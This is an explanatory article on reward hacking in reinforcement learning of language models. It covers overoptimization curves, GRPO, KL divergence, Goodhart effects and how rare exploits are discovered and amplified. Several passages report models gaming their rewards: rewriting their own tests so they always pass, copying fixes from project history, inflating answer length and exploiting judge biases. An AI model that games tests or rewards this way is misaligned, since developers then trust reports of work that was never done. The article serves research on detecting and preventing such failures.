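# Gradual decline or sudden exploits: how proxy rewards fail in long reinforcement learning runs

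## Proxy reward, true quality and what a training run records

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a system tries something, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text, to make the model better at answering questions, solving mathematics problems or writing software. What developers want, such as a helpful answer or a program that works, is hard to measure millions of times, so they score something easier to measure instead. Training then raises that score, whether or not the quality they care about improves. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the score without doing the intended task.

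There are two accounts of how a proxy reward fails over a long run. In one, true quality declines gradually, along a curve that an engineer could fit and extend. In the other, the model finds an exploit that dominates its outputs within tens of updates.

### One training step

The model in training is the *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In each training *step*, the policy generates several responses to each prompt in a batch. Each scored response is a *rollout*; for an agent that uses tools, the rollout is the whole trajectory of actions. The score is the *proxy reward*. An optimizer then updates the policy's parameters once, to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

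*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on its reasoning model, describes the 10,400-step run that produced an early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, for a total of about 5.3 million scored responses, far more than anyone could read. To save time, the system generated 8,192 responses at once and split them into 16 batches, so most updates used responses from a slightly older version of the policy.

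The update rule was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. If a group of $G$ rollouts earns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, each one gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and the update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, within a limit on how much any one update should change. Take 16 rollouts with pass-or-fail rewards. If eight pass, each pass gets +1 and each failure −1. If only one passes, it gets about +3.9, and the fifteen failures get about −0.26 each. If all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points to this side effect of dividing by the standard deviation: questions that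 nearly every rollout gets right, or nearly every rollout gets wrong, carry extra weight. Nothing in the formula depends on *why* a rollout scored well.

Researchers also track how far training has moved the policy. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

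The KL divergence from the starting policy is the average increase in log probability since the start of training, taken over responses $y$ that the trained policy writes to a prompt $x$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means the two policies are identical. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate that drawing 1,000 responses from the starting policy and keeping the highest-scoring one gives a divergence of about 6 nats, and 60,000 draws give about 10. They plot their results against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. In their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

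To keep the policy near a reference, many runs subtract a small multiple of the KL divergence between the two from the objective. The DeepSeek run used a multiplier of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to limit drift over the whole run.

KL divergence is a poor guide to how much a policy's behavior has changed, though. Gao and colleagues warn that a small, targeted change to a policy can alter its behavior a great deal while adding little KL. For example, suppose 1% of the starting policy's responses to a prompt use a certain trick. A policy that always uses the trick, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence from the starting policy of only $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats, which is less than that from picking the best of 1,000 responses.

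### Where the score comes from

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), sorts proxies by whether they come from a model of human preferences, an AI judge, or a programmed check.

A **learned reward model** is a neural network that scores a response with a single number. Developers train it on pairs of responses, each labelled to show which is better. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs labelled by another of its language models. It kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length so that the reward model would not learn to favor long ones. Any feature that was more common in the preferred responses, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, can raise the score whether or not it helps the reader.

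A **judge model with a rubric** is a language model that checks each response against a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria written for that prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies this way on medical and science questions. The reward is the share of the total weight that the judge marks as met, so a response marked as meeting criteria worth 6 of 10 points earns 0.6. The judge can be wrong about a criterion. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge they trained with, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, compared with 92% for GPT-OSS-120B. The rubric can also be incomplete. In the rubrics they classified, 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, and only 8.6% was for correctness or for leaving something out.

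A **verifier** is an automatic check that accepts or rejects a response. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with a known one; for software, it runs a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses verifiers to compute the reward. DeepSeek's researchers chose verifiers for reasoning tasks because they had found learned reward models prone to hacking in large runs. But a verifier can't detect problems it doesn't check for. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes coding agents whose tests run only on the final state of the code, so a patch passes whether the agent debugged the program, copied the original fix from the project's history or altered the tests.

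Is there a proxy that avoids the problem altogether? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a precise form. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected proxy reward of a policy and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected true reward. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

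A proxy and a true reward are hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy counts the attic and bedroom, no change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

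That second proxy also fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected true reward of 0.5. A robot that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies that can randomize, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Language models randomize, so it seems sensible to assume that any useful proxy for them is hackable. The definition does not specify whether training will move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, or how fast.

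### Three curves, and why two are usually missing

Every run produces a proxy reward curve, since training requires the proxy reward. The *gold reward* is a measure that stands in for true quality in a study and is not used in training. The third curve is the *exploit rate*, the fraction of sampled responses that use a particular exploit. An *exploit* is an identifiable behavior that earns proxy reward without doing the intended task. The *baseline rate* is the exploit rate before reinforcement learning starts, and *onset* is the first step at which the exploit rate passes some threshold, which varies by study.

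Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small environment in which all three are visible. The policy gets a number puzzle: combine the given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It receives two files, one for the solution and one with the test, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test returns True. The gold reward is 1 if the expression solves the puzzle as originally posed. A rollout with proxy reward 1 and gold reward 0 is a hack. It follows that

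$$P(\text{test passes}) = P(\text{passes and solved}) + P(\text{passes and not solved}).$$

If a run logs only the proxy reward and the pass rate climbs from 40% to 90%, the policy may have become much better at puzzles or much better at cheating. The logged curve is the same in both cases.

Outside such environments, the gold reward is usually too expensive to measure. Gao and colleagues wanted human preferences as their gold standard but found that enough labels would cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. Mahmoud and colleagues used three frontier models as the reference, which required three calls per criterion and prompt at every checkpoint, and they note that many developers have no such panel. A more basic obstacle is that developers would train on any cheap and accurate measure of quality, which would then become the proxy.

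The exploit rate is missing for another reason, which is that people can't count an exploit until they know what it is. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports an after-the-fact count: of 873 coding trajectories from one model's training data, 19.4% passed their tests with a patch that behaved differently from the correct fix on a case the task described. The audit needed the correct fix for comparison, and its figure presumably includes both deliberate shortcuts and mistakes that the tests missed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead plants known exploits whose use a program can detect with certainty. This gives a reliable rate for the planted exploits but no information about any that the designers did not think of.

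### Gradual decline and sudden exploits

In the gradual model, proxy and true quality agree well over ordinary responses but gradually diverge as optimization favors responses unlike those the proxy was built for. Gold reward rises, peaks and declines along a smooth curve, which Gao and colleagues fitted with a short formula in $d$. Raising the proxy reward past the point where gold reward stops rising is *overoptimization*. Answer length is the standard example. Singhal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that reward gains in three settings came largely from longer responses, and traced the bias mainly to the reward models. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO against a learned reward model. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, its average answer grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while its score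 fell from 40.1 to 33.9. In the training run they plot, length grew steadily throughout, with no sudden failure. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, the same model's score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 as its answers doubled in length, so the measured effect of longer answers on quality depends on the benchmark.

In the sudden model, true quality and proxy reward rise together until the policy finds a specific exploit. Because the exploit scores higher than honest work, its share of rollouts multiplies and true quality drops. The clearest example is a program that rewrites its own tests. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on some 15,600 example solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated, and then ran reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rarely cheated at first, but within 100 steps it learned to overwrite the test so that the test always returned True. Its exploit rate rose from near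 zero to a peak between 80% and 90%. Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat.

The idea of a sharp break is older than these experiments. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed proxies in simulations and games and found what they called phase transitions in four. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, small policies learned to merge cars onto a highway smoothly, while larger ones stopped the merging cars on the ramp so that everyone else could drive faster. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating visible trends would not catch every case. But these breaks appeared between smaller and larger networks, not between earlier and later steps of one run, and the agents were not language models, so the results are weaker evidence about training time than people sometimes assume.

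The two models differ on whether early data can help predict later failure. If decline is gradual, the gold curve already bends early in the run, and a fit to that part should roughly locate the peak. If failure depends on an exploit that no rollout has yet used, the early curves look just like those of a run that will never fail, so they can't be used to predict the failure. If the exploit is present but rare, the gold and proxy curves would show almost no sign of it, but counting the rollouts that use it might reveal a good deal.

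Predicting either a gradual decline or a sudden exploit requires a measure of quality besides the proxy reward. When DeepSeek's researchers trained with their helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems, fell. They therefore used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. If quality declines gradually, engineers can choose such a limit from earlier runs and expect it to work in later ones, but if the decline starts when the policy discovers an exploit, the limit protects only runs in which the policy hasn't found it by then.

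## Fitted curves for gradual decline

The gradual model goes back to Gao and colleagues, who wanted to measure how far one can optimize a policy against a reward model before quality suffers. Their gold standard was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It scored pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the response with the higher score was labelled as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. Because the gold model's labels contained no mistakes, the proxies' errors came from their limited size and limited data.

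The policies were GPT-3 models, usually with 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues optimized them against each proxy in two ways. The first, *best-of-n sampling*, draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy. The resulting KL divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which researchers conventionally use as its value. The second, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.

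To make the scores comparable, they set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to unit variance, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting policy's average. With both methods, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

### The two formulas

The gold curves fit two short formulas in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

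$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between methods and may differ between proxies. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the gold reward gained per unit of distance early on, and $\beta$ controls how fast that gain shrinks.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is where the slope is zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

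Putting $\log d^* = \alpha/\beta - 1$ back into the formula gives a peak height of $\beta d^*$. Gold reward returns to its starting level when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, or $d = e \cdot d^*$, about 2.72 times the distance to the peak. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, with height $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. Gold reward then returns to its starting level at twice the distance to the peak.

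With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$ in the reinforcement learning formula (illustrative values, not fitted ones), gold reward peaks at about 3.1 when $d^* = e^{2.33} \approx 10.3$. By $d \approx 28$ the policy is no better than when it started. KL is the square of $d$, so the peak comes at about 106 nats and the return to baseline at about 786. A plot of gold reward against KL will show a quick rise and a very long decline, because the return to baseline takes $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much KL as the peak.

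If $x$ is the distance divided by the distance at which gold reward peaks, then gold reward as a fraction of its peak is $x(1 - \log x)$ for reinforcement learning and $x(2 - x)$ for best-of-n. Curves from the same formula therefore differ only in the scale of their axes.

| Distance, as a multiple of the distance to the peak | Gold reward, RL formula | Gold reward, best-of-n formula |
|---|---|---|
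| 0.25 | 60% of peak | 44% of peak |
| 0.5 | 85% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 75% |
| 2 | 61% | 0% |
| 2.72 | 0% | −195% |

In the runs without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the first column can also be read as an approximate count of steps. In this model, a run that peaks at step 1,000 would still have 89% of its peak gain at step 1,500, so stopping somewhat late loses little. The run would lose all of its gain by about step 2,700.

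The location of the peak is more sensitive because it depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from $d = 10.3$ to $d = 20.1$ (from 106 to about 403 nats).

Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$ for reinforcement learning fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while a single value of $\alpha$ worked for all proxy sizes. In the formula, a smaller $\beta$ with the same $\alpha$ makes the gold score peak later and higher. The amount of preference data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave better gold scores.

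Constants fitted for PPO don't carry over to best-of-n, or vice versa. PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement or damage. Plots of gold reward against proxy reward look much more alike for the two methods, although PPO reaches a higher peak.

Both formulas are empirical. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near $d = 0$, where its slope becomes infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which keeps the slope finite, but the fits extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried replacing the logarithm with a power of $d$, but the best fits had exponents so small that the curve was still close to logarithmic.

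### Noise, drift and averaging

Gao and colleagues try to explain why gold reward declines gradually instead of suddenly using Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Two versions of the law are relevant to their curves.

*Regressional Goodhart* is selection on noise. Suppose the proxy reward is $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the gold reward and $Z$ is independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy reward $\hat x$ is

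$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If signal and noise have equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is on average only 2 points above average in gold reward, and the other 2 points are noise. A higher proxy reward still means a higher expected gold reward at every level, so this kind of noise can make gold reward lag behind the proxy but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues interpret the $\alpha$ term this way. Proxy reward also grows roughly in proportion to $d$, and the difference between its slope and $\alpha$ would be the share of the optimization that goes into selecting noise.

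The conclusion depends on the error having a thin tail, meaning that very large errors are very rare. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results for other distributions. If the true goal has a heavier tail than the error, optimization stays useful. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, the benefit shrinks to nothing and then turns into harm, because more of the highest-scoring responses have very large errors.

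*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when the policy drifts outside the region where the proxy was trained. For example, if the longer answer was always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may keep favoring longer answers after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main cause of the decline in gold reward, and they attribute most of the $\beta$ term to it. If they are right, the smooth fall in $\beta$ with proxy size means that reward models become smoothly more robust as they grow.

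This explanation is plausible, but the split between the terms is an interpretation that no experiment tested in isolation. When a reader of the online summary objected that such effects needn't separate so neatly, Gao and colleagues replied that simple independent noise can be separated cleanly but the rest is "a bit blurry".

The curves are smooth partly because they average over many prompts. Gao and colleagues give the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At $n = 10$, the answer with the highest proxy score is a sponge, which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. At $n = 100$ it is a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At $n = 3{,}000$ it is a bore hole and at $n = 30{,}000$ a pothole, with gold scores of 0.27 and 0.55. The proxy score never falls as $n$ increases, but the gold score jumps up and down, so the formula describes only the average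 over many questions.

Best-of-n has a further source of smoothness. Rank all of a policy's responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and let $u$ be the fraction that a given response outscores. The best of $n$ draws then has density $n u^{n-1}$. If $r(u)$ is the gold reward at rank $u$, the average gold reward, as written out by Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, is

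$$\int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

Raising $n$ gradually shifts weight toward the top ranks, so the average gold reward varies smoothly with $n$ even if $r(u)$ drops abruptly. For example, suppose the top 0.1% of responses by proxy reward all use one exploit and have a gold reward of 0, while all other responses have a gold reward of 1. The average is then $0.999^n$, which is 0.90 at $n = 100$, 0.37 at $n = 1{,}000$ and practically zero at $n = 10{,}000$. Since a single exploit can produce a smooth best-of-n curve, a smooth curve isn't evidence that the decline comes from many small errors.

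An imperfect proxy does not always produce a peak. In the simplest counterexample, from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the proxy is too high by the same amount everywhere, so it still ranks responses perfectly and optimizing it does no damage. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes for the gold curve. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the outset. The shape depends on how gold reward varies among the responses that the proxy ranks highest.

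### How much testing the formulas had

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$. They then ran an experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, and the formula predicted the new part of the gold curve well. The sixtyfold increase in samples raised the KL divergence only from about 6 nats to 10. This took $d$, the variable that the formula uses, from 2.4 to 3.2, or 30% beyond the known range.

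Gao and colleagues tested the reinforcement learning formula less rigorously. They fitted its constants to the low-KL part of each run and compared the extrapolation with the rest. But they had chosen the formula's form after looking at complete curves, so the later data had influenced the choice. They also failed to find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which is a problem because it is the only curve that every run produces.

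Policy size mattered little. A 6-billion-parameter policy began with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. By contrast, some of Pan and colleagues' agents switched strategy abruptly as their size increased. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two sizes are few, and both policies had the same simple task, writing one text response to one prompt.

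Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably improve gold reward, so the gap between them widened. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Their most important caveat concerns what they call *adversarial Goodhart*, in which a policy actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak for this but warned that stronger ones might not be. They advised caution in extrapolating the trends because such behavior could bring "phase changes" that break them. Their setup also gave a policy few opportunities for manipulation, since it had no files to edit and no tests to overwrite. Because the most abrupt exploits were unavailable, the curves are weak evidence about how an agent that can edit its own tests will fail.

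The gold standard was itself a reward model, so the experiments exclude any failure in which a response fools human judges.

### Reproductions with open models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download: a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Their 3,000-step PPO runs showed a similar rise and fall. With best-of-n, up to $n = 12{,}500$, the decline was hard to see until they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, about the rate at which human annotators disagree.

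They also trained five proxies of the same size on identical data, varying only the random seed. One of the five showed no overoptimization under best-of-n, and it had the highest validation loss, meaning it was the worst at predicting preferences on comparisons held back from training. So the gold curve may turn down for one proxy and not for another even when only the seed differs, and validation loss, the standard measure of a reward model's quality, didn't show which.

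The overoptimized PPO policies wrote very long and repetitive answers. When a user asked for the closest airport to Seattle, one policy named the right airport and then kept repeating that it was a major hub. Someone who knew to look for this repetition could have counted the responses that contained it, just as they could count coding exploits. The smooth average gold curve doesn't show how many responses were repetitive at each point in the run.

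To prevent the decline, Coste and colleagues scored each response by the lowest of the five proxies' rewards, so a bad response earned a high score only if all five overrated it. With best-of-n, this removed the decline completely. With PPO, removing the decline also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single proxy, PPO needed a weight of 0.2 to avoid decline, and the resulting policy was noticeably worse. With the ensemble, gold reward stayed stable even in a PPO run of 10,000 steps.

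Another remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would predict for it. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds of length $d/k$, with a new proxy for each round and the same constants throughout. Adding up the rounds gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k),$$

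which is $\beta d \log k$ more than a single round would give. In the earlier example, a policy that travels to $d = 28$ in one round ends up back at its starting quality. If it retrains the proxy halfway, it ends with a gold reward of about 5.8.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained the proxy between rounds, with four rounds of 6,000 PPO steps and mostly eight random seeds. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once KL passed about 200 nats. After retraining, gold reward stayed positive even at high KL in the variants that restarted the policy from its original state. The best of these variants trained each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far. The improvement shrank after three rounds for most variants, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

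These successes don't directly test the formula, which assumes that each round continues from where the last one ended. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy, it failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this partly to the policy's responses becoming less varied. This failure suggests that damage from one round can change the conditions for the next, which the formula leaves out by assuming fixed constants.

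The same shape has appeared when quality is measured by accuracy rather than by another reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as best-of-n draws more samples.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods train a policy directly on preference comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference policy. It uses no separate proxy reward model and samples no new responses during training. The policy defines an implicit reward, a multiple of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. One might expect these methods to avoid overoptimization if it came only from optimizing a policy against a reward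 model's errors.

Direct alignment algorithms are also prone to overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near its reference. As a stand-in for gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference increased. Under the looser constraints, policies often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

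Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a smooth hump in $d$ but don't distinguish between the two formulas, and the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula may be just one convenient choice. The curves also pool policies trained under different constraints, so they describe a family of runs more than the course of any one run.

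Policy size mattered more than it had for Gao and colleagues. The 1-billion-parameter policy began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter policy was less prone to decline and, with IPO, hardly declined at all. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because direct methods use one network as both policy and reward model, and Gao and colleagues had found that reward model size matters a good deal.

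Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example. One prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. The training objective is optimal whenever the first two responses are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them a probability of one half satisfies this, but so does a policy that always gives the third response, about which the data contain no information. With real text, the comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can shift probability to responses that nobody has judged. This mechanism is related to extremal Goodhart, though here training does not query a reward model outside its training data.

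### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

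Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. No policy can then gain more, on average, than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The proof combines two limits, one of which comes from the KL budget. Picking the best of $N$ responses produces a KL divergence of at most about $\log N$ nats, so a budget of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ responses. The largest of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the mean, which for $N = e^K$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Since $\sqrt{K}$ is $d$, this also explains the part of Gao's curves that rises in proportion to $d$.

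The other limit comes from the data. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ different responses and gives no information about any others, so choosing one of the others is no better than choosing at random. About $2pM$ of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. Even with the exact gold reward of each, a policy could do no better than the largest of $2pM$ draws, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above the mean. The ceiling is the lower of the two limits.

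The ceiling is also nearly reachable. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses uses all $M$ comparisons and ranks those responses. Choosing the highest-ranked relevant response, within the KL budget, then comes within a factor of about $\sqrt 2$ of the ceiling once $K$ and the amount of relevant data are large.

More data raises the ceiling very slowly under this law. With $p = 0.01$ (again an illustrative value) and ample KL budget, the ceiling would be about 4.2 standard deviations with 300,000 comparisons and 4.7 with three million.

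Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and sampled 8,192 responses from a fixed policy for each of 128 new prompts. They then selected among these responses by best-of-n, or reweighted them toward higher proxy reward to imitate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold reward at any amount of optimization, and they fitted a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to ten such peaks.

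With error-free labels, the fit explained 97% to 99% of the variance ($R^2$) for all three proxy sizes and both methods. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the error-free ones, it explained 95% to 96%. A straight line in $M$ fit far worse, explaining 57% for the smallest proxy with error-free labels. In the same case, $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0% and the proposed law 99.2%. These two forms are hard to tell apart because $\sqrt{\log M}$ only goes from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole experiment. The data firmly establish that returns to preference data diminish roughly logarithmically.

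Gold reward eventually falls in Gao's account, but in this theory it levels off. The theory's proxy is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy's expected proxy reward and expected gold reward are equal, and a larger KL budget can never reduce either. Real reward models are not ideal estimators, and Aouad and colleagues warn that gold reward can fall if the KL budget grows faster than $\log(pM)$, but their law gives no rate for such a fall. They fitted only the peak of each curve, so the high $R^2$ values are not evidence about the shape of the decline after it.

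They trained no policies either, which limits the use of their advice on choosing a KL budget. For 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ is less than 13 nats. Coste and colleagues estimated that most of their PPO runs stayed within 150 nats, though some went further, and PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Stopping a PPO run at 13 nats might therefore end it well before its peak. Gao's formula remains the main quantitative description of the falling half of the curve in reinforcement learning, and the evidence for it is a good fit to runs in which policies could do little except write text.

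## How a rare exploit is found and amplified

A coding agent may be able to edit its tests or hard-code the expected outputs, and one such exploit can earn full reward on many prompts. For an exploit to become common, the policy must first produce it by chance (*discovery*), and training must then reinforce it (*amplification*). Discovery depends mostly on how many rollouts the run samples, while amplification depends on the update rule and on which other behaviors earn reward.

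### Waiting for the first sample

Suppose each rollout uses the exploit with probability $p$, independently of the others. A batch of $B$ rollouts then contains at least one use with probability $1-(1-p)^B$, which is close to $Bp$ when that product is small. The expected number of steps until the first sample is

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-p)^B} \approx \frac{1}{Bp}.$$

With $B = 256$, the wait is about 4 steps if $p = 0.001$ and about 390 steps if $p = 0.00001$. Both baseline rates would look like zero on a plot of the exploit rate.

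The wait also varies a lot between runs, since its standard deviation is about as large as its mean. With the rarer exploit, 5% of runs sample it within the first 20 steps, and another 5% still haven't sampled it after 1,170. Long runs can find very rare behavior. If an exploit occurred at a constant rate of one in a million rollouts, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would contain about five uses of it.

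The chance of sampling an exploit changes as the policy trains on other responses. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows that updates tend to strengthen whichever option the policy already samples most, which can make a rare exploit rarer. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) proves that as an option becomes rare, the expected size of the update to its logit (the score that sets its probability) shrinks in proportion to that probability. But ordinary training can also help the policy discover an exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that policies exploited a judge model's bias sooner if the feature the judge favored tended to appear in good answers anyway.

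The formula also assumes that the exploit is equally likely on every prompt. Suppose instead that the policy always uses it on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest. The average rate is still 0.001, but with 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts for each, the expected wait for the first exploit is about 62 steps instead of 4. When that prompt comes up, all 16 rollouts use the exploit and earn the same reward, so they give GRPO no learning signal.

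A whole response can be rare without containing any rare token. Ten successive choices with a probability of 0.3 each have a joint probability of about 0.000006. Reinforcement learning might therefore pick up a behavior with a baseline rate of 0.00001 even if it seldom promotes rare tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the positions in the text where training had changed the next-token predictions most. Under one training method, only about 5% of the trained model's top choices there had started with a probability below 1%, and under another almost none had.

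*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides a rough check on the formula with 325 runs on programming problems. It defines onset as the step at which half the rollouts contain a hack, so its measure covers amplification as well as discovery. Increasing the number of rollouts per prompt could bring earlier onset, as the formula suggests, but a higher initial exploit rate did not always do so.

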